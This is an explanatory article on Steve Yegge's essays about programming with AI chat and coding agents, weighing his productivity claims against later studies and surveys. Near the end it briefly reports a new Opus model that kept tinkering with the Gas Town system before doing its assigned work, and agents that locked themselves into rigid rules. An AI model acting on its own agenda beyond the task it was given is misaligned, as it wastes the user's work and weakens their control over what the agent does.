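# Steve Yegge's "The Death of the Stubborn Developer": its argument, its predictions and what happened next

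## Who Steve Yegge is and what he argued before December 2024

*The death of the stubborn developer* is an essay about programming with artificial intelligence (AI) that the American programmer Steve Yegge published in December 2024 on the blog of his employer, Sourcegraph. The company sells software for searching and understanding large bodies of code. By 2024, large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, could write and explain code on request, and programmers disagreed about how much of their work to give them. Yegge argued that the developers in trouble were those at any level of seniority who refused to program mainly by chatting with an LLM. This revised his claim from six months earlier that junior developers were the ones in danger.

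According to his website, Yegge served in the US Navy, took a first job at Geoworks, where he wrote everything in assembly language, and then worked at Amazon from December 1998 to 2005. He spent about the next thirteen years at Google, where his biggest project was Grok, a map of the connections within Google's code that helped engineers find their way around it. After a stint at Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, and a couple of years off, he joined Sourcegraph as head of engineering in September 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT came out. In February 2024 he gave up the post to work as an ordinary engineer on Cody, the company's AI coding assistant, because he felt he did not understand the new technology well enough as a manager.

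Programmers knew Yegge mostly for his long, rude and funny essays. Gergely Orosz, in *The Full Circle of Developer Productivity with Steve Yegge*, recalls that "Get that job at Google" (2008) was among the best preparation then available for the company's interviews. In 2011 Yegge accidentally published an internal memo telling Google that Amazon was far better at building platforms. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, in *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, says Yegge's reputation as a provocateur began with that memo. Because of this history, many people read Yegge's 2024 announcement that a whole class of developers was finished, and expected him to exaggerate.

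### Completion, chat and agents

The dispute is about how much of the job a developer hands over to AI. Suppose a developer has to fix an online shop that charges for delivery twice whenever a customer enters a discount code.

Code completion suggests the next few lines while a developer types, but she still does nearly everything herself. She reads the complaint, finds where the shop adds up an order, works out that the discount routine runs the delivery calculation a second time, and starts typing the fix. The tool suggests the rest of the line, and she either accepts it, which saves some typing, or types over it. Then she runs the tests.

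When coding by chat, the developer describes the fault in a chat window and pastes in the function that totals the order, along with a failing test. The model replies with an explanation and a rewritten function. She reads it, copies it into the project and runs the tests again. A different test may now fail because the invoice page relied on the old behaviour and its code wasn't in the chat. She then finds and pastes in that file and asks again. In the December essay, Yegge reduced the human's part to a loop of fetching context (the information the model needs) and integrating answers.

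A coding agent takes over that loop. The developer types one instruction, to stop the double charge and add a test for it. The program has the model search the files, edit the code, run the tests, read the failure on the invoice page and try again, until it finishes or gets stuck. She reviews the change at the end. The glossary in IT Revolution's *Vibe Coding Audio Supplement* (2025), which accompanies a book Yegge later co-wrote, distinguishes agents by their ability to keep track of where they are in a task and work towards a goal by themselves. In a November 2024 podcast, SourceForge's *The Evolution and Future of AI Coding*, Yegge told programmers that "with CHOP, you're the agent", using his name for the chat method. He thought it would be years before real agents worked, a view he had dropped by the time he wrote *Revenge of the Junior Developer* (2025).

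### From "Cheating Is All You Need" to "The Death of the Junior Developer"

Yegge was enthusiastic about models before he argued for chat. In March 2023, an internal poll at Sourcegraph found that about two-thirds of the staff were negative or indifferent about using LLMs for code. In *Cheating Is All You Need*, Yegge (2023) tried to change their minds. He had asked ChatGPT to write a small program for Emacs, his text editor, that would print the first paragraph of *A Tale of Two Cities* and turn every word containing an "i" red. The program worked the first time. When colleagues objected that nobody could trust code from a model, he replied that nobody can trust code from any source, including themselves, which is why programmers use code review and tests.

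That reply is fair as far as it goes, but it leaves open how long the checking takes, and Yegge's arithmetic here was too optimistic. He reckoned that if the model's draft is 80 per cent right and the programmer repairs the rest by hand, she does a fifth of the work and is five times as productive. This assumes that the faulty fifth takes a fifth of the time to fix and that finding it takes no time. If writing the code by hand takes 1 unit of time, and prompting, reading and checking take *c*, the speedup is 1/(0.2 + *c*). With *c* at 0.3 the speedup is twofold instead of fivefold, and with *c* at 0.8 there is no speedup.

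The other half of the essay was about how little text a model could take in at once. The models of early 2023 accepted between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, fragments of three or four characters each, so at most about 100,000 characters. Yegge compared this to taking an index card into an exam on a whole textbook. Competing assistants all relied on much the same models, he argued, so the winners would be those best at choosing what to include in the limited space. That made AI coding a search problem, and Sourcegraph had spent ten years building code search. At the end he presented Cody, a product plug he had warned readers about at the start. When a developer asked for a test of some function, Cody searched the codebase for the relevant pieces, sent them to the model with the request, and could put the reply into her editor.

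By mid-2024, Yegge thought language models were good enough to change who did the work. *The Death of the Junior Developer* (2024) is dated 24 June on bmannconsulting.com, though Yegge later called it a May post. The essay drew on his conversations with developers at different companies and on examples from law and publishing. At one law firm, he wrote, models did junior associates' tasks so well that the firm increasingly needed only senior associates, who described each task to the model and reviewed the result. In publishing, he saw the market moving towards senior writers who were also good at prompting, because that was faster and cheaper than hiring junior people. Gene Kim, a co-author of *The DevOps Handbook* who helped with the essay, estimated that a model made his own writing two to three times faster.

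Yegge got both stories from Kim. In Kim's retelling that October, the legal one came from a friend who had been managing partner of a fifty-person firm and was using a model to do work he would normally have given to an associate. The story is plausible, but one partner's habits are weak evidence of how many juniors law firms were hiring.

Yegge coined the term chat-oriented programming (CHOP) for having the model write the code through conversation while the programmer supplies context and fits the answers into the project. He dated the practice to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in mid-May, little more than a month before he wrote the essay, and thought it was arguably on its way to being ten times faster than working with completions. He predicted that models would write practically all source code within a few years, and could even see it happening in 12 to 18 months. His timeline later changed.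 In August he restated the essay's premise with a timeline of 18 to 24 months, and in the November podcast he gave line-by-line programming five years to die out.

### Why seniors were supposed to gain most

In August, Yegge took the argument to Kim's technology leadership conference in Las Vegas. In *The Death of the Junior Developer, and Other Lessons Learned* (Yegge, 2024), he told managers that completions were a gimmick and that chat made a programmer five to ten times faster. To explain the advantage of seniority, he described a cook who is promoted to head chef and given a crew of robots to do the chopping and frying. The result depends on the chef, so a bad cook with robots makes a large bad meal.

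In October, in a follow-up conversation under the same title, Kim asked Yegge to substantiate the five- to tenfold figure, and Yegge was more careful. He said the gains came in spikes. Chat sometimes gave him five or ten times his usual speed, sometimes only double, and sometimes no gain, and occasionally it set him back. He said every answer from a model would be partly wrong, so checking had to become a bigger part of the job. This account is much closer to the formula with *c* in it than to his 2023 calculation. He also said the spikes were getting wider and closer together, but gave no figures.

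Yegge did offer an example from Sourcegraph, whose head of AI had used a model to build a context ranker, a component that decides which pieces of code are most worth showing to the model. The company would have given an intern six to eight weeks for that sort of project. The head of AI reckoned it would have taken him at least a week by hand, and with the model he finished in an afternoon or a day (Yegge gives both figures). Compared with a five-day week, a day is five times faster and half a day is ten times faster, which matches the range Yegge claimed. However, the comparison rests on an expert's guess about how long the job would otherwise have taken, and it is the kind of job people like to talk about because it went well.

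Kim found programming with AI productive but difficult. In about two hours of working with Yegge, he made a tool for creating video summaries from screenshots of what he was watching, which he thought would have taken him a week. Kim knew the codebase, had used GitHub's Copilot assistant for hundreds of hours and had heard Yegge's talk, but Yegge still had to keep telling him to stop typing code and use the model. Yegge concluded that the average developer would struggle more. In the November podcast he guessed that fewer than one in a hundred developers worldwide worked this way. The early reports of large gains therefore came from a tiny group of keen and mostly very experienced people, and nobody could infer from them how much other developers would gain.

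Yegge argued that experience still matters a great deal when a model writes the code, mainly because someone has to check the output. Code can do exactly what the developer asked and still be terrible, and a senior sees this at a glance where a junior may not. He also argued that seniors are better at dividing a large problem into pieces that a model can manage. Taras Glek, who worked on a rival chat tool called ChatCraft, disputed the first point in LeadDev's *Why it sucks to be a junior developer right now* (2024). He said Yegge was assuming that only seniors can evaluate a model's output. Glek argued that models free juniors from the struggles with syntax that slow them down, so employers can give them harder problems.

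Yegge partly conceded this. He told the podcast that he could not judge code in Scala, which he did not know well, and that in such cases a developer can go back and ask the model whether the code is good and secure, and what a reviewer would say about it. A junior can ask those questions too, so the senior's advantage is smaller than the kitchen comparison suggests. The senior still has some advantage because the answers come from the same sort of system that made the mistakes.

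In October, Yegge classed every developer who preferred to wait and see as junior, "even if they've been in the industry for 30 years". This defines "junior" by attitude, which fits poorly with an argument that rests on what decades of practice teach. On the podcast a few weeks later, he said the June essay had really been about the death of the stubborn developer, a phrase that became his next title.

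### Willison's response and Yegge's commercial interest

The most useful early reaction came from Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog about working with language models. In *The Death of the Junior Developer*, posted on 12 July, Willison (2024) pointed out that Yegge worked on Cody and was "hardly an unbiased source of information". But he said the anecdotes matched what he had been seeing himself, and that he had found the chat method surprisingly effective on a few small projects. He also highlighted Yegge's story of a tempting proposal from GPT-4o that would have done long-term damage, and that only an engineer with a deep understanding of the problem would have caught.

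Willison's agreement was about a way of working. On hiring, he had recently leaned the other way. A month earlier, in *Generative AI Is Not Going To Build Your Engineering Team For You*, Willison (2024) had warmly recommended an essay by Charity Majors, co-founder of the software company Honeycomb, who argued that teams must keep hiring juniors because people become senior by learning on the job. The two views are compatible, since chat may work very well for experienced developers without giving employers a good reason to stop training people.

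Yegge had the commercial interest Willison pointed to, and he never hid it. When he joined Sourcegraph, he promised in *Introducing Steve Yegge* to be "generating a lot of hype" around its code platform. In Las Vegas he told the audience that any of the leading assistants would do, then described the kind of company that ought to look at Cody. He added that Sourcegraph had concentrated on supplying models with context and had not worked on agents. His employer therefore stood to gain if developers took up chat, and to gain for longer if agents were slow to arrive, and he was forecasting both. Sourcegraph's chief executive, Quinn Slack, told LeadDev that the end of junior developers as we know them was coming "for sure", but he had the same commercial interest, so his agreement adds little support to Yegge's argument.

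Yegge could still have been right despite his commercial interest. He had left a senior post to write code every day with the tools he was describing, and he readily acknowledged their faults. But that interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who were not selling an assistant, and in mid-2024 there was little. Willison's small experiments supported the claim that chat worked for a skilled programmer on a small project. The only support for the tenfold gains and the disappearance of junior jobs was testimony from Yegge and the people he had talked to.

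## Why the essay says refusal, not seniority, puts developers at risk

Yegge kept most of the reasoning behind "The Death of the Junior Developer" when he wrote its sequel six months later, but he decided that "junior" had been the wrong word.

### From leaf tasks to holdouts

In his December essay for Sourcegraph, Yegge starts from the idea that every sizeable software project is a task graph, a set of tasks and subtasks that depend on one another. Leaf tasks, such as writing a login library or modernising some old tests, are small and fairly self-contained, so teams often give them to juniors. Interior tasks combine the leaves into a working product and take a lot of planning and coordination. Yegge compares the AI model to a 3D printer that can make every part of a car, though someone still has to put the car together.

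Yegge says that by about May 2024, models could do most leaf tasks and even some interior ones, including on large projects. That left people mainly with planning and coordination, which managers don't usually give to beginners. Juniors therefore lose the work they were hired to do and would have learned from. Yegge borrows a comparison from the researcher Matt Beane, who found that surgeons using robots need less help from trainees, so the trainees get less practice.

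The argument so far has been about juniors, but Yegge had seen some juniors take to chat and rise quickly while many seniors seemed to be falling behind. He had also talked to two companies with opposite patterns. At one, the juniors had adopted chat and the seniors refused, calling it a gimmick. At the other, the seniors had adopted it and the juniors refused because they thought it would take their jobs. No rule about seniority fits both companies, so he concluded that developers who do not make chat their main way of programming are "getting left behind", whatever their level. He accepted that a few people had legitimate reasons for not using chat, but thought those reasons were fast disappearing.

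The examples of the two companies show that developers at any level might refuse, but not that refusing harmed them. The new rule also doesn't solve the original problem. Learning chat stops colleagues from outpacing a junior, but if models do the leaf tasks, even a junior who is excellent at chat has fewer beginner's tasks to learn on, and her employer needs fewer people like her. Yegge says juniors are "deeply affected" and that their path to seniority is broken or at least damaged, yet his only advice to them is to learn chat.

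The evidence better supports his claim that seniority is a poor guide to who holds back. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft engineers in early 2026 as they gained access to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run by typing commands. In any given week, the most junior engineers had 13 to 14 per cent lower odds of trying it than mid-level ones, and engineers one step above mid-level had 22 per cent higher odds. Years at the company made almost no difference. Colleagues' use of the tool mattered far more, with an engineer's odds of trying it about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager already used it.

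"Stubborn" describes a personal trait, but the study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggests that a good deal of adoption depends on who a person works with. The researchers could not tell whether engineers copied their colleagues or whether similar people tend to work together. The engineers who passed over Copilot CLI were also not necessarily holdouts, since they already had completion, chat and an agent in their editors.

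### What Yegge conceded, and his case for optionality

Yegge told people to switch immediately, but he acknowledged many problems. He wrote that models hallucinate wildly, meaning they confidently make things up. Chat favors people who type fast, read fast and can handle large amounts of text, and some developers gain much more than others. The learning curve seemed to be getting longer rather than shorter, as one would expect. There was no teaching material, nobody knew how to interview for the skill, and companies had no agreed way to measure whether it was working. Gene Kim was assembling a group to devise metrics, modeled on the DORA measures he had helped create for software delivery.

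These concessions make waiting look more reasonable than the title suggests. A developer who tried coding with chat in 2024, got poor results and found nobody to teach her was not obviously being stubborn by waiting. Yegge answered that people mostly learn to code with chat by doing it, so anyone who waits for better tools also misses the practice.

Besides speed, Yegge made a more interesting argument, which he called optionality. He wrote that chat makes a developer extraordinarily faster at things she is bad at or has been putting off, even if it may not help much with things she already does well. It also lets her try several designs where she once had time for only one. If a team is choosing a database and each trial version takes a week to build, it will probably build one and live with it. If a model cuts each trial to a day, the team can build three against the same specification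 and compare them before choosing. Easier migrations also make a bad choice easier to undo. In a passage that Willison quoted that December, Yegge said such choices used to be "one-way doors", Amazon's term for decisions that are very hard to reverse.

The benefit in that example is a better database, which a measure of time saved would miss. But when AI makes work quicker, people can also be tempted to do things that hardly matter. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard for her data because AI makes it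 quick, although the project barely needs one. The respondents were volunteers reporting on their own work, and METR suspects their estimates are too high. The gap between the two answers is still a useful warning, because optionality helps only if the extra options lead to better decisions.

### How far faster leaf tasks can speed up a project

Yegge claimed that chat gave a minimum productivity boost of 30 per cent and could "easily go to 10x, 20x or more in some situations". His task graph provides a way to check both figures. In a hypothetical project, with numbers that are not Yegge's, leaf tasks take 12 days and interior tasks take 8 days. The model speeds up only the leaf tasks.

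| Speed of leaf tasks | Leaf days | Interior days | Total days | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| About 1.6 times faster | 7.4 | 8 | 15.4 | 1.3 times |
| 5 times faster | 2.4 | 8 | 10.4 | 1.9 times |
| Instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2.5 times |

If leaves make up a share *p* of the work and get *s* times faster, the whole project gets 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Yegge's 30 per cent is therefore a modest claim, since it needs leaf tasks to go only about 1.6 times faster. A tenfold gain requires leaves to be more than 90 per cent of the work, because at exactly 90 per cent they would have to take no time at all. A small self-contained program, like the video tool Kim built with Yegge, may be nearly all leaf, so tenfold gains on such jobs are believable, but they are little evidence of what to expect on a large product with many people working on it.

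The table overstates the gain by assuming the model creates no new work. If reading and checking its output adds two days to the interior tasks, the project with leaves done five times as fast takes 12.4 days, and the gain falls from 1.9 to 1.6 times. The table also leaves out any speedup on interior tasks, which would raise the gain, since Yegge said models could already do some of them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar ceiling in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted code completion and two generations of agents made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes) but only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions for users).

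To explain the difference, Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI output can replace human effort at the later stages, at 0.25. In the imaginary project it is zero, because no number of finished leaves can replace a day of planning. Any value below 1 means that the total gain has a limit, no matter how much code AI produces.

There is evidence that AI produces large gains on individual tasks. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, which gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher who did the analysis regards those figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. Anthropic reported that its staff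 merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. His estimate assumes the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

### Testing the 30 per cent minimum

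The 30 per cent figure came from internal studies that Sourcegraph's partners and customers had shared with the company. Yegge said it held "across the board", even for engineers who complained about chat and believed it slowed them down. He called the figure conservative and said he would stop labelling his case for chat as opinion, because it was becoming established fact. But he didn't name any of the companies, give sample sizes or explain how anyone had measured productivity. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that nobody knew how to measure AI's impact on coding. Customers who volunteer their results to a supplier are also likely to be the satisfied ones.

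The best test from the months after the essay contradicted Yegge's argument. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run at METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent.

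The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Yegge promised a 30 per cent productivity gain, which would mean 23 per cent less time, so the developers believed they had got roughly what he promised when they had actually slowed down. Yegge described the opposite illusion, in which engineers feel slower but are faster.

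Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the model's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt quicker. Yegge's essay contains another possible explanation. He calls chat addictive and jokes about "random reinforcement", the irregular rewards that keep people at slot machines. Developers who mainly remember chat's best results will overestimate how much it helps on average. A developer's sense of whether chat speeds up or slows down the work is weak evidence, whether it comes from a holdout or an enthusiast.

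Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from 16 developers working on mature projects that averaged over a million lines of code. The slowdown was larger on issues the developers knew well, which fits Yegge's remark that chat may not help much with what a person already does well. The trial therefore does little to weaken his argument about optionality, though it contradicts a minimum gain that is supposed to hold for everyone.

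Results improved with better tools, though by how much is hard to say. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on task time. The 23 per cent reduction implied by Yegge's figure is within the interval for the returning developers but not the one for the recruits.

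METR calls this very weak evidence, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The missing tasks are likely those where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger than the estimates. The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

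Field studies avoid this difficulty by observing people at their ordinary work, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double output within a year. The study measures output by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging them) per engineer. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output after taking up AI with her own earlier output, and with that of colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months.

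Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026 the preferred estimate was a gain of 1.46 times, and developers with nine months' use had roughly doubled their output. The average effect over the whole period was smaller, between 14 and 42 per cent depending on the statistical method. Yegge's 30 per cent is near the middle of that range. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a similar effect at Microsoft, where adopters of command-line agents merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

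The study by He and colleagues also supports Yegge's decision to drop seniority. Gains ranged from 27 per cent for ordinary engineers to 42 per cent for seniors, but the differences between engineering grades were not statistically significant. The age of the code mattered more. The gain was 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been zero. That fits the slowdown Becker and colleagues found in mature projects, but again fits poorly with "across the board".

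Some of the work also moved to other people. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The company was a favourable case because it set no limits on AI spending, and its developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Pull request counts are also a better measure of activity than of value.

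By 2026, a gain of about 30 per cent was ordinary for developers who used AI regularly, but much of it came from coding agents, which Yegge had told people not to wait for. No public evidence supported 30 per cent as the minimum gain from chat in December 2024, and the figure was probably wrong for experienced people working on large codebases they knew well.

### Whether the assembly comparison holds

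Yegge ends by likening holdouts to the programmers who were still writing assembly language in 1990. Assembly spells out a processor's instructions one by one, while a compiler generates them from a program in a more readable language. The assembly programmers objected that the generated code was too slow, and Yegge admits they had a point at the time. Once compilers caught up, he says, "their doom was sealed", and he predicts the same for people who write code by hand.

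The comparison is weak because programmers can ignore a compiler's output more safely than a model's. Given the same program and settings, a compiler produces the same instructions every time, and the rules of the programming language determine what those instructions must do. Compilers have bugs, but so few that most programmers never read the output. A model may produce two different programs from the same request, and even if it always produced the same one, that program could be wrong. The bigger problem is that an English request rarely settles what the program should do. For example, "Stop charging twice for delivery" doesn't specify whether a discount code should apply to the delivery charge.

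Chat also differs from a compiler in what the programmer keeps. Programmers who use a compiler keep the program they wrote and can regenerate the machine instructions whenever they like. With chat, they keep the generated code and usually throw the conversation away, so somebody has to be able to read and repair that code later. A programmer who moved to chat in 2024 therefore still needed to read code, whereas one who had moved from assembly to a compiled language could forget most of her assembly. Using chat is more like handing work to a capable but erratic colleague, which is close to Yegge's earlier comparison to a head chef with a crew of robots.

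Yegge's point that a tool's present faults are a poor reason to expect it to stay faulty still holds. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried an "AI-created" label by April 2026, and nearly a third of all pull requests got no human review. Developers there had begun to treat a model's code somewhat as they treat a compiler's output, though the model's code has no comparable guarantee of correctness. The share of changes they later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

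Yegge's own career also fits badly with the doom he describes. He mocks people for writing assembly in 1990, but he was still writing it at Geoworks after that. On the SourceForge podcast he praised his colleagues' tools there, including a debugger he thought better than today's. He said that more than twenty of them later went to Amazon, which rated them above any other group it had acquired, and that many rose to important positions. This is one talented group, remembered fondly by a former member, but its members stayed with assembly for years, changed when they had reason to, and did well. Yegge's urgency would be justified only if chat took so long to learn that latecomers could never catch up. The developers in the 2026 field study took about nine months to double their output, and someone who started late could plausibly make up that delay.

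## The prediction that chat would outlast autonomous agents

Yegge expected chat to last for years, so he thought developers who held out against it in 2024 were making a bad bet. Holding out could have been reasonable if coding agents were about to take over the copying and pasting, because a developer could then skip chat and learn to use the agents when they came.

### What Yegge predicted in December 2024

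In the December essay for Sourcegraph, Yegge said the only thing left to disagree about was how long chat would last. His "totally unproven but educated guess" was at least three years, with a good chance of up to ten, because assembly language had taken so long to fall out of use. He and his colleagues also believed that a human, not a model, would manage the task graph above the leaf tasks.

The first prediction can mean that many people would go on using chat, in which case it runs until at least December 2027. It can also mean that chat would remain the best way to program with AI, which events could refute much sooner. The second meaning matters more, because Yegge was answering people who expected agents to replace chat and was telling readers which skill to learn.

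Yegge's main evidence was Devin, an autonomous coding agent launched in March 2024 to "delirious fanfare". He had heard nothing about it for eight months. He had heard of other general-purpose agents in development, but had seen none that developers could use.

Yegge based this on a general argument about how programming changes. High-level languages, cloud computing and code editors all began as small tools that were barely worth using, and grew over many public releases. If agents were to follow the same path, he reasoned, a crude but usable one should already exist. He couldn't find one, so he suspected that the remaining investors were hoping for a single breakthrough, and he doubted they would get it.

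Yegge also reported the opposing view of Idan Gazit, senior director of research at GitHub Next, GitHub's experimental group. Gazit complained that a chat model can produce the answer but can't act on it, so the programmer has to do all the fetching and pasting. He wanted something that any ordinary programmer could use without learning much, and GitHub's first attempt was Copilot Workspace.

Yegge agreed that tools should do this work, but he thought reliable ones were years away. Meanwhile, Sourcegraph was trying to speed up the human's loop by fetching context faster and providing a button to apply the model's answer. Developers would still have to run tools and read logs by hand until somebody integrated those steps too.

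He did think it "plausible enough" that something less ambitious than a fully general agent could handle much more of the task graph than chat could. He was talking to a couple of companies about special-purpose agents, though he wasn't counting on them to succeed.

### Claude Code and the change of mind

In February 2025, Yegge was still promoting chat and announcing a book with Kim called *The CHOP Handbook*. In *Why Coding By Hand Is Dead* (2025), Yegge showed an audience a task graph with agents starting at the bottom, on jobs such as writing code and tests. He said it was "still gonna be a few years before this stuff is really that good", so he thought many companies were overreacting to AI, some by firing engineers who refused to use it. He was talking about AI coding in general, including agents.

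Claude Code appeared at about the same time. By 9 March, Yegge had been using it for a couple of days. In a post that Willison quoted, he described it chewing through old bugs "like a wood chipper fueled by dollars". He called it clunky, but said it made the other tools, including Sourcegraph's own, feel antiquated. Later that month, about three months after predicting years of chat, Yegge reversed his position in "Revenge of the Junior Developer", telling sceptics to drop whatever they were doing and try a coding agent, ideally one launched after 1 March.

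In *Beyond the IDE*, a talk in Las Vegas later that year, Yegge (2025) attributed the advance to Anthropic having "put chat in a loop". Claude Code found its own context using grep, an ordinary command for searching text, so it didn't need the elaborate systems for choosing context that Yegge had backed in 2023. He and Kim had to rewrite their book, which came out as *Vibe Coding*.

Gazit's objection had therefore been right about what to automate. Yegge's argument about small beginnings also held up well. Claude Code was an awkward terminal program that asked permission for each tool it used. In March Yegge still described the new agents as "nigh-unusable for most devs". They could manage small and medium tasks, but one told to fix every open ticket would get almost nowhere. They improved through frequent public releases, as he had said a successful tool would.

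Yegge got the timing wrong. The way tools develop once they exist can't be used to predict when the first usable one will appear or how quickly the next versions will follow. Assembly was a poor guide to the pace because agents could use the same models that already powered chat. The missing part was mostly the loop, and the models were improving fast. In a February 2026 interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), Yegge estimated that the gap between new Anthropic models had shrunk from about four months in early 2025 to about two.

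### Six waves, each five times as productive

In "Revenge", Yegge sorted programming into six overlapping waves. The first four were traditional coding, completions in 2023, chat in 2024 and single coding agents in the first half of 2025. He expected agent clusters next, in which one developer runs many agents in parallel, and then agent fleets in 2026, in which other agents supervise the coding agents and call the developer only when they get really stuck. He thought a developer with a fleet could run more than a hundred agents.

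Yegge wrote that each wave, from chat onwards, was "conservatively" about five times as productive as the one before. That would make chat 5 times as productive as coding by hand, single agents 25 times, clusters 125 times and fleets 625 times. One day with a fleet would equal about two and a half years of working days by hand. He claimed far less in his budget advice in the same essay, where he said a developer could look after two agents for around $100 a day and "easily double" her output.

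Three months earlier, Yegge had given 30 per cent as the minimum gain from chat. Both figures can be true if the least successful engineers gain 30 per cent and a skilled user can reach fivefold. But in Las Vegas he instead attributed a gain of about 30 per cent to completions, the older tool, and one of three to five times to chat. He mentioned no new study to explain the change.

If each wave instead added 30 per cent to the last, single agents would be 1.7 times as productive as coding by hand, and fleets 2.9 times. Those figures are much closer to the rough doubling that He and colleagues found after nine months of use.

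### Gas Town and the claim to be on schedule

By the time of the Las Vegas talk, Yegge had decided that single agents were too hard for most people to use. He was running a dozen at once, and when he asked who else did, he saw one raised hand. Agents working in parallel couldn't see one another's changes. One might write a web portal while another rebuilt the system underneath it, and then have to rewrite the portal. Yegge had hoped to unveil software for managing parallel agents, but he had started building it only three weeks earlier.

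Yegge released a system called Gas Town on 1 January 2026. In the launch post, quoted in Today in Tabs' *All Gas Town, No Brakes Town* (2026), he said it would help with "the tedium of running lots of Claude Code instances". O'Reilly noted that the design included a managing agent called the Mayor. In *How to think about Gas Town*, Klabnik found some well-tried ideas, such as programs that supervise other programs, under the odd names, but described the whole as an experiment that might not work. Three days after the launch, Yegge called it "just barely smart enough" and "definitely sloppy" in *The Future of Coding Agents*.

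Yegge (2026), in *Welcome to Gas City*, records that by May he had moved all his work to a successor to Gas Town that other people had written. He was harsher in August, when Yegge (2026), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, wrote that Gas Town had "effectively burned down" and that he had only ever used it to build itself. The final straw was that a new version of Anthropic's Opus model always tried to tinker with Gas Town before starting any real work. He had since built a private system called Wheelhouse and given up on making reusable ones.

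In the same August essay, he wrote that the predictions in "Revenge" were "going exactly on schedule", because he was running fleets of agents and budgets were soaring. He did release a fleet manager on time, but he had used it only to build the fleet manager itself, which is weak evidence that fleets had arrived. He also said he was working about twelve months in the future. If so, everyone else would catch up around August 2027, roughly a year and a half after the "early 2026 at the latest" he had promised. The schedule held only for Yegge, but in "Revenge" he had told companies how much to budget for all their developers.

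Some companies did follow, though few would reorganise as readily as Imprint. *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) describes a year at the company, which got every engineer using Claude Code daily in January. In April it set up about ten separate workspaces on the developers' machines. In June it replaced its issue tracker because the old one was holding the agents back, and in July it introduced "Agent Fleet", a system for coordinating agents.

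Agent fleets were still experimental in November 2026. Software Engineering Daily's *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories* (2026) introduces Yegge as working "at the far edge of what is currently possible". A software factory is a team of persistent agents with names and roles that write code around the clock. Yegge thought the basic components were starting to converge, but he also described agents that had locked themselves into rigid rules.

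### How many developers used agents

Surveys give a better idea of ordinary practice. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 49,000 developers in 2025. About 31 per cent used agents at least once a month, Tech Brew (2025) reported in July. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that daily use at work had risen from 14 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent in April 2026.

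Yegge's own estimates were lower. In Las Vegas he estimated that 1 or 2 per cent of developers used agents. In February 2026 he put the figure at no more than 20 per cent and said that "most people use chat". In April he wrote that most of the industry, including Google, had 20 per cent expert agent users, 20 per cent outright refusers and 60 per cent still using chat tools. In the replies Willison collected, Google's Addy Osmani said more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agents every week, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false". Yegge said that people at Google had since backed him up in private.

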